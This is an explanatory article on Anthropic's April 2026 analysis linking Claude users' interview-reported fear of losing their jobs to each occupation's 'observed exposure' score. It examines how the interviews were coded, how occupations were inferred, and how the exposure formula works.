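# Worry about losing jobs to AI and Claude usage by occupation in Anthropic's April 2026 survey report

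## The interviews and what Anthropic reported

People who use the AI model Claude are more likely to say that AI threatens their own jobs if they are in occupations where Claude does more of the work. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported this in April 2026 after analyzing interviews with about 81,000 users. Software engineers, for example, worried more about losing their jobs than elementary school teachers did.

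The finding comes from Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026). Maxim Massenkoff led the analysis and wrote the text, and Saffron Huang led the interview project. Anthropic already published data on what people ask Claude to do in a series called the Economic Index, but that data didn't show whether users expected to keep their jobs. The interviews let Massenkoff and Huang compare Claude usage and worry about job loss by occupation.

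Anthropic measured usage with observed exposure, its score for the share of an occupation's tasks that Claude does at work in Anthropic's data. The score weights tasks by the time workers spend on them and counts automated use more than assisted use. Anthropic measured worry with a classifier, meaning Claude prompted to read a person's answers and assign them to a category.

### How the interviews worked

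Claude also conducted the interviews, through a tool called Anthropic Interviewer that Anthropic (2025) introduced on 4 December 2025. The tool asks a set of planned questions in a chat window and makes up follow-up questions as the person answers. A pop-up on the Claude.ai website invited people with Free, Pro or Max accounts who had signed up at least two weeks earlier. The invitation was open for a week, and a session took 10 to 15 minutes.

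In that week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the first report on the results. Nearly half of the respondents were in North America (roughly 23,000) or Western Europe (roughly 15,000). Of all respondents, 81% said that AI had already taken a step toward what they wanted from it.

The main questions, as Anthropic printed them, did not mention jobs. The interviewer began with "What's the last thing you used an AI chatbot for?" and then asked "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The next questions were whether AI had taken a step toward that vision, and whether it could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". People who talked about losing work had usually raised the subject themselves, most naturally in reply to the last question. A mention of job loss is therefore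 fairly good evidence of worry, but the lack of one is hard to interpret. Someone who fears for her job but wished for AI to cure a disease may well talk about medical errors instead of her job.

Anthropic acknowledged that asking about hopes first could have kept people focused on the positive, and that they may have put less effort into the later part of the interview. It excluded people who did not answer the question about concerns. According to Anthropic's privacy notice for the December sessions, the interviewer could draw on a user's earlier conversations if that user had switched on Claude's Memory feature.

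### The dates

Anthropic has used the same tool for several studies, and their dates and sample sizes are easy to mix up.

| Date | Event | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a trial of the interviewer and opens the public interview | 1,250 professionals (trial only) |
| One week in December 2025 | The public interviews take place | 80,508 people with personal Claude.ai accounts |
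| 18 March 2026 | Anthropic publishes its general report on people's hopes and fears | The same 80,508 |
| 22 April 2026 | Anthropic publishes the economic analysis by Massenkoff and Huang | The same 80,508 |
| 22 April 2026 | Anthropic launches the monthly Economic Index Survey | A new random sample of personal account holders each month |

The trial is the most likely to cause confusion, because Anthropic described it in the same post that opened the public interview. Its 1,250 participants came from crowdwork platforms, where people do small paid tasks online, though all of them had another main job. The interviewer asked them specifically about AI in their work. Among the 1,000 from the general workforce, 55% expressed anxiety about AI's impact on their future. That is far higher than any figure for job worry from the December interviews, probably in large part because the questions were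 different.

The Economic Index Survey is also separate, although it launched on the same day as the April report. Anthropic (2026) designed it to ask users directly how their role or organization has changed and what they expect at work over the next year. None of its answers went into the April figures. Anthropic (2026) published the first findings in June.

### Where jobs ranked among people's concerns

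Jobs and the economy ranked second among the concerns in Anthropic's general report, raised by 22.3% of respondents. Unreliability, which includes invented facts and the work of checking for them, ranked first at 26.7%. Loss of human autonomy and agency was third (21.9%), followed by the fear that people will lose the habit of thinking for themselves (16.3%). Existential risk, the possibility that AI escapes control or wipes out humanity, was at 6.7%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one interview could count under several headings, and respondents raised 2.3 concerns on average. About 11% raised no concern.

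Although concern about jobs and the economy ranked second, it predicted a person's overall attitude to AI better than any other concern did, and Anthropic inferred that the issue was more salient to people than the rest. The concern was more common in richer regions. In North America, 24.6% of respondents raised it, compared with 18.2% in sub-Saharan Africa.

The heading covers unemployment, stagnant wages and economic inequality, so the 22.3% would include someone who expects AI to enrich a few companies but does not fear for her own job. Elsewhere in the general report, Anthropic gave a figure of 18% for the narrower category of economic displacement. About 14% of all respondents expected displacement, while 4% had experienced it first-hand, which could mean seeing it happen to somebody else. One of the people with direct experience was a technical support specialist in the United States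 whose employer had ended the job in May to replace it with an AI system.

Anthropic gave a third figure in the April report, writing that one fifth of respondents voiced concern about economic displacement. The quotations beside that figure describe different worries. A market researcher thought that AI might replace their own work in the future. One software developer was uneasy about companies using AI to replace junior positions, and another complained that project managers had started handing out harder assignments once AI arrived. The three figures (22.3%, 18% and one fifth) are close enough to be easily confused. None of them is limited to people who think their own job is at risk.

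In March, Anthropic wrote in the general report that worry about displacement is "spread fairly evenly across job categories". Five weeks later, it reported that worry rose with exposure and that engineers and teachers differed widely. Both statements can be true because they describe different quantities. The March statement concerns displacement in general, across the job categories people gave, while the April finding concerns threats to the respondent's own role, across occupations ranked by how much Claude does in them. An accountant and a nurse could be equally gloomy about AI's effect on employment, with only the accountant fearing for her own job. Anyone who quotes the April result as a fact about "worry over AI and jobs" in general still has to account for the March statement.

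### The April figures

Massenkoff and Huang used a narrower code, perceived job threat, to compare worry with usage. It covers respondents who said AI was already replacing or substantially reducing their own role, or was likely to do so soon. For each occupation, they plotted the share of respondents with this code against the occupation's observed exposure, then fitted a straight line. Anthropic reported that perceived job threat rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in exposure. On the fitted line, two occupations 50 points apart in exposure would differ by 6.5 points in the share of people who feel threatened.

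Anthropic also reported that people in the top quarter by exposure mentioned the threat three times as often as people in the bottom quarter. "Three times" sounds like a much bigger effect than "1.3 points per 10", but both can describe the same data because few people in the bottom quarter mentioned the threat. Exposure can only run from 0 to 100%, so the fitted line can rise by at most 13 points. If the top quarter's share is triple the bottom quarter's and the gap between them is at most 13 points, the bottom share is no higher than 6.5% and the top share no higher than 19.5%. These limits assume that both groups sit near the fitted line, which they may not do exactly. They suggest that most respondents, even in the occupations where Claude does the most, never said that their own job was in danger.

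Anthropic itself gives the contrast between software engineers and elementary school teachers as an example. The contrast fits the usage data, since people use Claude disproportionately for coding.

In the April report, early-career respondents were much more likely than senior ones to express concern about job displacement, although Anthropic could infer career stage for only about half of the sample. The researchers also had Claude rate how far AI had changed the pace of each person's work, from much slower (1) through no change (4) to much faster (7), and compared the ratings with perceived job threat. The relationship was U-shaped. People whom AI had slowed down felt more threatened, including artists and writers who found it too rigid to help with their work and also expected it to make work in their field harder to find. Among everyone else, perceived threat rose steadily with the speedup.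 Massenkoff and Huang found this economically sensible because the future of a role is less certain if the time its tasks take is shrinking fast.

Respondents also expressed a good deal of satisfaction alongside this worry. The average productivity rating was 5.1 on another seven-point scale, where 5 means "substantially more productive". That average excludes the 42% of respondents who gave no clear indication either way.

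### Anthropic's interpretation and its caveats

Anthropic stated its conclusion more strongly at the end of the report than near the start. In the closing discussion, it wrote that people's intuitions "track the usage data" and that they worry most about AI's effect in the jobs where Claude does the most work. Near the start, it called the correlation "initial evidence" and "consistent with people being broadly aware of AI's diffusion and potential impacts".

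The careful version is easier to defend. "Track" suggests that people have noticed where AI is doing the work and adjusted their fears to match. A software engineer could arrive at the same fear by reading about layoffs at technology companies, without knowing how other engineers use Claude, and the fitted line would look the same. The stronger sentence also shifts the subject slightly, from people's own jobs to a comparison of occupations. Each respondent with the job-threat code had spoken about their own job, and the ranking of occupations appeared only when Anthropic grouped the answers. The interviewer did not ask people to judge which jobs AI will affect most.

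Anthropic also describes observed exposure in two ways, as the percentage of a job's tasks for which people use Claude and as its "measure of AI displacement risk". The second description adds the hypothesis that workers are more likely to be displaced from jobs where people use Claude for more of the tasks. A reader who accepts it will take the correlation between exposure and worry as proof that the people who worry more are the ones more at risk.

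The first caveat at the end of Anthropic's report is that the respondents were holders of personal accounts who chose to answer. Anthropic's main concern about this was that such people might be more inclined to see AI's benefits as flowing to themselves. The Decoder's *Claude survey*, a news article on the report, made the same point more strongly, noting that the survey excluded enterprise users and that a person who takes up AI independently is in a different position from one whose employer provides it to get existing work done faster. Neither Anthropic nor The Decoder worked out how this affects the figures on job threat, and the direction is hard to guess. Enthusiasts may be less fearful than their colleagues, but they may also have a clearer view of how much of their work Claude can do, and the speedup result gives some reason to think that this would make them more fearful.

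The second caveat is that the researchers did not ask directly about much of what they analyzed. They inferred occupation from the reply to the opening question about chatbot use, or from remarks elsewhere in the interview. They inferred career stage from similar hints, classing people who mentioned homework as early-career and those who mentioned running a business as senior. Anthropic accepts that some of these inferences could be wrong. Mistakes would be easy to make with some participants, such as a delivery driver who was using Claude to start an e-commerce business and a landscaper who was building a music application.

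The last caveat is that the questions were open-ended, so every measure in the report depends on what people brought up. One fifth voiced a concern about displacement, but the share who would have agreed with one if asked could be a good deal larger. Anthropic concluded that structured surveys, with direct questions on these topics, should confirm the findings. It still called the large share of economic concerns "a strong signal in itself", which is reasonable, given how many people raised them unprompted.

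## How free-form answers became a measure of job worry

Perceived job threat, the measure that Anthropic compared with Claude usage, is a count of people who said in the interview that AI was already taking over much of their role or was likely to do so soon. Anthropic calls these people "concerned", "worried" and "nervous" at different points in the April report, but the definition doesn't mention any emotion. Anyone who thought this but didn't say so in the interview isn't counted.

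Many people may believe that their job is at risk and never bring it up, so counting mentions doesn't measure how many people hold that belief. The count also gives little information about how probable people think job loss is, since the interviewer's planned questions didn't ask for the percent chance of losing their job within a year, as a survey can. Nor does the count measure anxiety. Someone with a large mortgage may lose sleep over a 10% chance of losing her job, but she probably doesn't count under the definition, because a 10% chance is not "likely". A colleague about to retire who is sure that AI will take over his role counts if he mentions it, even if he doesn't mind at all.

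Anthropic's chart of perceived job threat by career stage is titled "Concern about economic displacement", which makes it easy to confuse perceived job threat with the broader economic displacement concern that one fifth of respondents voiced. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), a paper on AI coding tools, made a different mistake by applying the one-fifth figure to "workers in AI-exposed jobs", when it covers all respondents, whatever their job. A reader of the paper would take it for the rate among people like software engineers and might assume that everyone else worried less.

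### Which quotations fit the definition

Anthropic printed quotations from respondents without the codes Claude gave them, so the table below applies the published definition to the quotations. The first four people appear in the April report and the last two in the general report from March. Their full interviews may contain remarks that would change how they are coded.

| Respondent | What they described | Whose job | Does it fit perceived job threat? |
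|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Constant concern about "eventually" losing the job to AI | Their own | Unclear, because "eventually" may not be soon |
| Market researcher | AI "may replace my work" in the future | Their own | Probably not, because it is only a possibility and has no date |
| Software developer | Companies using AI to replace junior positions | Other people's | No, unless the developer is junior |
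| Software developer | Harder assignments from managers since AI arrived | Their own | No, because the work got harder but did not shrink |
| Technical support specialist | An employer who ended the job to use an AI system | Their own, now lost | Yes |
| Writer | An employer who replaced them with an AI | Their own, at an old job | Yes, for the old job |

The part of the April report about who worries opens with the software engineer, who was "100% concerned, pretty much 24/7 concerned". The 100% describes how strongly the engineer felt, not the chance of losing the job. The engineer's "eventually" could mean next year or in twenty years. If Claude applied the near-term condition strictly, the measure may therefore exclude the most vivid statement of anxiety in the report. If Claude counted it anyway, the measure is looser than its definition and includes some worry about losing jobs in the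 distant future. Vague statements like this one and the market researcher's are probably common when people talk about the future, so the share of people given the code could depend a good deal on how strictly Claude read them.

Someone who lost a writing job to AI may now work in another field. If Claude recorded their new occupation but also counted the old job loss, it would attribute the threat to the wrong job.

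### How Claude coded the interviews

Massenkoff and Huang first prompted Claude to find direct quotations in which respondents indicated that AI put their own role at risk. Claude then had to decide whether the role in each quotation was the speaker's own and whether the change was under way, likely soon or more remote. The April charts show the percentage of people "indicating some job threat", which suggests that Claude chose from several levels and that the researchers combined the levels for changes already happening and changes likely soon.

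Asking for quotations is a sensible precaution because a person can check whether the quoted words support the code. Some interviews are still hard to code. *anthropic research subject #80,508* is a blog post by a participant who works as a programmer for a startup and saved his whole conversation. He told the interviewer that tools needing almost no input scared him, because "maybe I'm not providing value by being specific", and that he did not want to be the AI's "human button pusher". Someone coding the interview could take these remarks as describing a threat to his role. But under the definition he should not count, because he never said that he expected to lose work, and although he objected to people who want AI to replace "broad swaths of the economy", he thought this was nowhere near happening.

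The March report gives some idea of how much the classifier's instructions can matter. When Claude sorted people's answers to the question about concerns, Anthropic found concern about unreliability in 26.7% of interviews. When Claude instead looked anywhere in the same interviews for complaints that unreliable AI got in the way of good decisions, the figure was 37%. Since a change of instructions can move that share by ten points, the share for perceived job threat can't be assumed to be exact to within a point or two.

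Classifier mistakes also distort Anthropic's "three times as often" comparison more than the slope of its fitted line, at least if the mistakes are equally common in all occupations. As a made-up example, suppose that 4% of people in low-exposure jobs and 16% in high-exposure jobs really said that their role was at risk, and that Claude wrongly flags 2% of the other people in each group. The measured shares would be 5.9% and 17.7%. The gap would barely change, from 12 points to 11.8, but the ratio would fall from four to three.

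The April report's appendix includes example prompts that show what the researchers told Claude to look for, but measuring how often Claude got the answer right requires people to code some of the same text and compare their answers with Claude's. Anthropic has published this kind of check before, for a study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025. It released an appendix with the definitions and prompts for the study's classifiers, a manual validation, and a separate test of how well the classifiers judged sentiment.

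### What silence could mean

Suppose that 30% of software engineers and 30% of teachers believe that AI will soon take over their role. If half of those engineers mention it but only a sixth of the teachers do, the measured shares are 15% and 5%. Engineers would appear to be three times as worried although the two groups believe exactly the same thing. In general, and leaving classifier mistakes aside:

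share who mention a threat = share who believe in one × chance that a believer mentions it

The interviews give only the left side of this equation. Low figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how many people believe their job is at risk, and differences between occupations can come from either term on the right.

People in some occupations were probably more likely than others to mention job loss. The opening question asked about their last chatbot use. An engineer would often answer with a work task, and the conversation could stay on work, while a teacher who had last asked for a recipe would start with a topic outside work. People's wishes also influenced which concerns they raised. Anthropic classed 18.8% of respondents as wanting "professional excellence" from AI and 9.4% as wanting it to solve problems of society. Job loss is a much more natural concern for the first group to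 raise.

The follow-up questions also varied. *Interview with Claude* (2025) is a transcript published by a visual effects artist, who told the interviewer that generative AI had dried up the small projects that paid his bills. Claude later asked him what role he saw for himself in a future where his skills had lost value. Claude had no reason to ask that of people who had not raised the subject. In *what the ai*, another published transcript, a participant who builds software and indie games criticized generative AI because the people behind its training data aren't compensated and the art lacks a human process. Claude asked about culture and creativity, and the participant's income never came up. The participant may feel secure, may not work in software professionally, or may have found art more interesting to talk about.

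A direct question can draw out worries that people wouldn't raise unprompted. In a separate Anthropic survey that asked Americans to rate possible harms from AI, 64% were at least somewhat worried about job loss. That question wasn't limited to the respondent's own job, so the figure can't be used to estimate what perceived job threat would have been if respondents had been asked about it directly. But it does show that a low rate of spontaneous mentions is weak evidence of how worried people are.

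Differences in what people chose to talk about could easily explain part of the gap between occupations. They probably don't explain all of it, because they would have to be as large as those in the example.

### How Claude inferred occupations

Claude also had to infer each person's occupation from their answer about their last chatbot use or from other indications. Those indications could be vague, as the descriptions beside the quotations in Anthropic's March report show. Some people are described as a lawyer or a software engineer, but others as an "employee", a "white collar worker" or, in one case, a "heavy AI user". The vague descriptions can't be matched with an exposure score, because each score belongs to a particular occupation.

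The opening question creates a more serious problem because it is about AI use. Suppose a woman says she last used a chatbot to fix a bug, and Claude infers that she is a software engineer. Software engineers have high observed exposure because people use Claude so much for coding. Using AI for coding would then determine both the occupation she is assigned and that occupation's high score. Anthropic would be comparing worry with something closer to what people do with AI than to what they do for a living.

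The inference is often right. The startup coder first said he had been writing code for the startup where he worked, which is good evidence of his job. The participant in *what the ai* answered "building software", which fits a professional developer, a student or a hobbyist equally well, and nothing later in the interview shows which is correct. If this person is a hobbyist who works in a shop, the label "software developer" moves someone who mentioned no threat to their job from a low-exposure occupation to a high-exposure one.

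The visual effects artist would be misclassified in the opposite direction. He had last used a chatbot, the coding tool Claude Code, to find out why a VPN program had broken his wifi. That answer alone suggests a computer technician. He named his profession only in his answer about concerns. A classifier that relied on the first answer would put him in a computer occupation, and his loss of work and income to AI would count as evidence that computer workers feel threatened.

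For people with side projects, even a full transcript may not point to a single correct occupation. Anthropic described the delivery driver who was starting an e-commerce business as a low-wage worker, putting the paid job ahead of the project. Yet the report's management category consists mostly of entrepreneurs using Claude to build a business, so a driver who talked a lot about the shop and little about driving could have ended up in that category. Another respondent said, "I'm a non tech guy but now I'm a full stack developer", meaning someone who builds both an application's interface and the systems behind it. He may have been describing a new career or a weekend project.

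### How wrong labels change the correlation

Random mistakes would make the link between exposure and worry look weaker than it is. Suppose Claude gives 20% of respondents an occupation at random, in proportion to how common each occupation is. Of the people with the label "nurse", 80% are there because they are nurses and 20% are a cross-section of everybody. The measured threat for nurses is then 0.8 times their true rate plus 0.2 times the overall average. Every other occupation moves toward the average in the same way, so the fitted line gets flatter:

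measured slope = (1 − share of random labels) × true slope

If 20% of the labels were random, the reported slope of 1.3 points would correspond to a true slope of about 1.6. Anthropic would have understated its finding if all the labeling mistakes were random.

If occupation labels are wrong in ways that depend on how people use AI, the errors can skew a comparison between occupations in either direction. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 software engineers and 1,000 teachers, 80 people in each group say that AI threatens their job, so the true rate is 8% in both. Claude labels 200 of the teachers as engineers because they code with it in their spare time. If 40 of these 200 feel threatened, perhaps because they have seen what the tool can do, the apparent rate is 10% among engineers (120 of 1,200) and 5% among teachers (40 of 800). If none of the 200 feel threatened, because coding is only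 their hobby, the apparent rate is 6.7% among engineers and 10% among teachers.

Either version is plausible. People who reported large speedups from AI perceived a greater threat, which favors the version with worried coders, but a hobbyist has no coding job to lose. The size of the bias depends mainly on how many people Claude labeled from their AI use alone and how their worries compared with those of real engineers.

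Claude also drew both the occupation and the job threat from the same interview. The remark "AI will finish off programmers" is a threat to the speaker's own role if she is a programmer, but a general concern if she is a teacher. If a teacher also codes and Claude labels her a programmer, it could both assign her a high-exposure occupation and wrongly count her remark as personal. These paired mistakes would strengthen the correlation. Having different people label the threat and the occupation would not fully prevent them, because anyone deciding whether a role is the speaker's own has to form some idea of what the speaker does.

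### People who stated their occupation

An obvious check is to repeat the comparison using only people who explicitly stated their occupation. A summary of the Anthropic report on Fabio Giglietto's website mentions a check of this kind on about 11% of respondents but gives no result, so it can't count as support for the correlation. That 11% would be roughly 8,900 people, a different group from the 11% who raised no concern about AI.

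A similar slope among these people would be good evidence that guesses based on AI use had not created the link. Selection could still bias the result, because people don't mention their occupation at random. The artist in *Interview with Claude* named his profession in the same sentence in which he said that generative AI had hurt his income. If others also mentioned their jobs because AI was threatening those jobs, the group would contain too many worried people, especially in some occupations. The group's 8,900 people would also average only about 30 per occupation across 300 occupations, so a single answer would move an occupation's share by more than 3 points.

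## How observed exposure is calculated

Anthropic compared perceived job threat with observed exposure, a score shared by everyone with the same occupation label. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) introduced the score in *Labor market impacts of AI* on 5 March 2026, seven weeks before the April report. They designed it to detect AI's effects on employment early and did not take worry into account.

The score combines a US government list of the tasks in each occupation, ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up, and data on what people use Claude for.

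### Occupations as lists of tasks

O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, lists tasks for about 800 occupations. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) used an August 2026 version with 18,838 task records, or a little over 20 per occupation.

For decades, economists have studied how technology affects jobs by looking at the tasks involved. In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane treated an occupation as a bundle of tasks and asked which ones a technology could take over and which it would complement. The approach suits AI because a model can often do part of a job. In Massenkoff and McCrory's example, AI can grade homework but can't manage a classroom, so teachers are less exposed than people who could do their entire job remotely.

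O*NET has one task list per occupation, so the score can't reflect differences between two teachers or work a teacher does that isn't on the list.

### Theoretical exposure

The ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. Human raters and a language model judged whether access to a language model would cut the time for each task by at least half without lowering the quality. The rating, called β, is 1 if the model alone is enough, 0.5 if it needs additional software (to look up information or process images, for example), and 0 otherwise. Yu gives the same scale as an equation:

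β = α + ½(γ − α)

Here α is 1 if the model alone is enough and 0 if not, and γ is 1 if the model is enough either alone or with additional software.

Massenkoff and McCrory calculated each occupation's theoretical exposure by averaging β over its tasks, and reported 94% for computer and mathematical occupations. They also described this average as the share of tasks that language models could theoretically perform. The average equals that share only if no task is rated 0.5. For example, a job split equally between tasks rated 1 and tasks rated 0.5 has an average β of 75%, although a model could speed up all of its tasks.

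The ratings are also old. Eloundou and colleagues assumed a model that could take in at most 2,000 words and had no access to recent facts. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the ratings, describes them as measuring what was technically feasible for a language model around early 2023. Current models can probably speed up some of the tasks that got a 0, but Anthropic leaves every task with that rating out of observed exposure, however often people use Claude for it.

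The rule has excluded little usage so far. Across four earlier Economic Index reports, 68% of Claude usage was for tasks rated 1 and only 3% for tasks rated 0, which leaves 29% for tasks rated 0.5. The excluded share could grow as people hand longer jobs to AI agents. Massenkoff and McCrory accept that the ratings could be updated, and *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) proposes basing them on what a 2026 AI agent with a browser and ordinary office tools could speed up.

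### Matching Claude conversations to tasks

The usage data come from August and November 2025, shortly before the December interviews. They include conversations in Anthropic's own apps and traffic through its API, which companies use to build Claude into their software. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) describes how Anthropic matches this usage to O*NET tasks. A classifier called Clio represents each conversation and each task description as a point in the same mathematical space, then assigns the conversation to the nearest task. If several tasks mean nearly the same thing, Anthropic splits the count among them.

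Anthropic also classifies conversations as work, personal or coursework, and a task counts as covered only if it has enough work-related use. In Massenkoff and McCrory's description, the number of conversations only determines whether a task passes this threshold. A task that barely passes counts as much as one with a million conversations, if people use Claude for both in the same way. Yin and Ogut describe the score differently, as the Eloundou ratings weighted by each occupation's share of conversations.

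Anthropic counts a conversation toward the occupations that list the task, regardless of the user's job. If an elementary school teacher uses Claude to fix the code of the school website, the conversation counts as usage for a programming task and doesn't affect the score for teachers.

The matching can also go wrong because the classifier usually doesn't know the user's occupation. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared chat data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot with a national survey that asked US workers which of their tasks they used AI for. The correlation across tasks was below 0.4 for every pair of the four sources. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to classifiers that put too many conversations under generic tasks. For example, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data were under "Edit written materials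 or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task.

A lawyer who asks Claude to tidy up a brief may therefore add to the usage for editors rather than lawyers. Such errors matter most for specialized tasks, because a legal task may miss the threshold if the classifier assigns much of its usage elsewhere, while a generic task passes easily either way.

### Automated and augmentative use

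The next step weights each covered task by how people use Claude for it. In automated use, a person hands over a whole task with little further input. Anthropic counts two patterns as automated: directive use, such as asking for a translation of a document, and feedback loops, such as asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) lists Anthropic's three patterns of augmentative use: validation of the user's own work, task iteration (refining something together) and learning.

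Massenkoff and McCrory gave fully automated use full weight and augmentative use half weight, because they expected automated use to better predict effects on jobs. API use also pushes a task toward full weight.

The balance between augmentative and automated use can change within months. In November 2025, Anthropic classed 52% of Claude.ai conversations as augmentative and 45% as automated, whereas automated use had been more common in its previous report. Such a change could lower an occupation's score even if people used Claude for the same tasks as before.

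Massenkoff and McCrory describe the half weight, the threshold and the treatment of similar tasks as judgment calls. They tried many alternatives and found that occupations stayed in nearly the same order. This is reassuring for the April comparison between the top and bottom quarters by exposure, since who is in each quarter depends only on that order.

The slope of 1.3 percentage points per 10 points of exposure is less secure because it depends on the size of the scores. If all use were augmentative and Anthropic gave it full weight instead of half, every score would double. The order would stay the same, but the slope would drop to 0.65. Real usage is only partly augmentative, so the drop would be smaller.

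### The formula and an invented job

The calculation that Massenkoff and McCrory describe can be written as:

E = Σ (sₜ × cₜ × wₜ)

- E is the observed exposure of the occupation.
- Σ means adding up the results for all of the occupation's tasks, and t stands for any one of them.
- sₜ is the share of working time spent on task t. The shares add up to 1.
- cₜ is 1 if the task is covered, meaning that β is 0.5 or 1 and the task sees enough work-related use of Claude. Otherwise cₜ is 0.
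- wₜ is 1 if the use is fully automated and 0.5 if it is augmentative. A task with both kinds of use falls in between, and the simplest rule would be wₜ = a + ½(1 − a), where a is the automated share.

The table applies the formula to an invented job in an insurance office.

| Task | Share of time | Covered? | Type of use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering claims data | 40% | Yes | Automated | 0.40 × 1 × 1 = 0.40 |
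| Writing letters to customers | 30% | Yes | Augmentative | 0.30 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| Inspecting damaged houses | 30% | No | None | 0.30 × 0 = 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.55, or 55% |

The 55% is hard to put into words because it falls between two shares of the time spent in this job: 70% for covered tasks and 40% for automated ones. If people began handing the letters over to Claude completely, the score would rise to 70%. If use of Claude for letters fell just below the threshold, the score would drop to 40%. An occupation whose workers used Claude for every task, but never handed a task over completely, would score only 50%.

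The time shares are estimates too. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which presents another exposure index, uses shares that other researchers derived from O*NET survey answers about each task's relevance and frequency. The choice of weights can change a score by several percentage points. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026), weighting tasks by time instead of by O*NET's core and supplemental categories lowers the theoretical score of telemarketers from 90.0% to 85.9% and raises that of business intelligence analysts from 94.1% to 99.1%.

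The formula doesn't include how well Claude does a task, so a task can count as covered even if Claude often fails at it, as long as people keep using Claude for it. Anthropic has published a separate measure of job exposure that accounts for Claude's success rate and the importance of each task, and found that it gives different results for which jobs are exposed.

### Published scores

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure at 74.5%, followed by customer service representatives at 70.1% and data entry keyers at 67.1%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption potential*. Customer service ranks high partly because companies increasingly use Claude for it through the API.

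The averages for broad groups, which Massenkoff and McCrory weighted by the number of workers in each occupation, are much lower. Their average for computer and mathematical occupations is 33%, compared with a theoretical 94%. Euronews' *How AI will reshape work* (2026) gives 35.8% for the same group and also gives figures for the other groups in the table.

| Occupational group | Observed exposure |
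|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 33% (35.8% in Euronews) |
| Office and administrative | 34.3% |
| Business and finance | 28.4% |
| Sales | 26.9% |
| Legal | 20.4% |
| Arts and media | 19.2% |
| Education and library | 18.2% |

Theoretical exposure, based on the 2023 ratings, is 90% for office and administrative work and 62% for sales. In both groups, observed exposure is less than half the theoretical figure.

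About 30% of US workers are in occupations with a score of zero, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards and bartenders. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) counts 379 such occupations. A zero means none of the occupation's tasks qualified as covered. Some bartenders surely use Claude to plan a menu or write to a supplier, but too little of that usage appeared under bartenders' tasks for any of them to qualify.

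The 75% for programmers is easy to misapply to the software engineers in the April report, because the US classification treats computer programmers and software developers as separate occupations. Programmers mainly write and test code from specifications that others draw up, while developers also work out what users need and design the software. Most people who call themselves software engineers would be classified as developers, a much larger occupation.

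Massenkoff and McCrory don't discuss scores for software developers or elementary school teachers in their text, though Anthropic released its occupation scores as a public data file. Group averages can't replace those scores, since the education group also includes professors and librarians. The predicted difference in perceived job threat depends on which scores are used. If developers and teachers each had their group's average score in the Euronews figures, their exposure would differ by 17.6 points, and the April slope would predict a 2.3-point difference in perceived job threat. If developers had the programmers' score instead, the predicted difference would be 7.3 points.

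### Why the score does not describe an individual worker

A programmer whose occupation scores 75% may use AI all day or not at all. Anthropic counts a task as covered once enough conversations match it, without knowing how many workers those conversations come from or how many others do the task without AI. The number who do it without AI can be large. In the national survey by Bick and colleagues, more than 20% of workers used generative AI in four out of five detailed occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one in six. For any given task, no more than 70% of the people who do it used AI for it.

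The score also doesn't measure how much working time people spend using AI, because a covered task contributes its full time share, before the weighting for type of use, even if most people still do it by hand. According to figures that Meng and Chen cite, employed US adults spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working time using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026.

In its spring 2026 survey, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own (their reported exposure). Their answers were higher than observed exposure but lower than theoretical exposure. Anthropic suggested that they exceeded observed exposure partly because the survey reached heavier AI users and partly because not everyone does every task in their occupation.

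### From usage to displacement risk

Anthropic describes observed exposure both as the share of tasks for which people use Claude and as a measure of displacement risk. The first description is roughly right, except that augmentative use counts for half. The second needs further argument, because displacement depends on what employers do once AI has taken over some of the work.

An employer could cut staff, have the same people do more of the remaining tasks, or take on more customers because the work has become cheaper. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) model this choice. Demand for an occupation generally falls as the average exposure of its tasks rises. Demand for telephone operators, for example, fell after automatic switching. But if a tool takes over only a narrow set of tasks, workers spend more time on other tasks, and demand falls less or may even rise. Their example is a tool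 that handles expense reports for academic economists.

Massenkoff and McCrory mention this possibility, along with a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which AI might affect employment only once it has reached every task in a job. They also cite work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on how much expertise the remaining tasks require. They chose average exposure as their main measure because it was simpler and because they were most concerned about large effects.

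The average can hide important differences in these models. Suppose workers in one occupation use Claude to augment all of their tasks, while workers in another hand half of their tasks over to Claude completely and do the rest without AI. Both occupations score 50%. In the Gans and Goldfarb model, only the first might see an effect on employment, because workers in the second still do half of their tasks without AI. Someone who sees full automation as the main danger would worry more about the second. The score isn't enough to determine which view is right, so Anthropic needs evidence from actual jobs, such as unemployment and hiring data, to support calling it a measure of risk.

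Theoretical and observed exposure differ for the task "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies." Eloundou and colleagues rated it 1, and Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could speed it up but hadn't observed Claude doing it. If the task takes 20% of the time in a medical office job, it adds 20 points to the job's theoretical exposure and nothing to its observed exposure.

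The zero correctly describes Claude usage, but how well it measures risk depends on why the usage is missing. Massenkoff and McCrory list legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checks among the possible obstacles. A law that requires a person to approve each refill could protect the work for years. If the only obstacle is that Claude can't connect to the clinic's software, an update could remove it in a few weeks. The occupation's score could then rise by up to 20 points without any improvement in the model.

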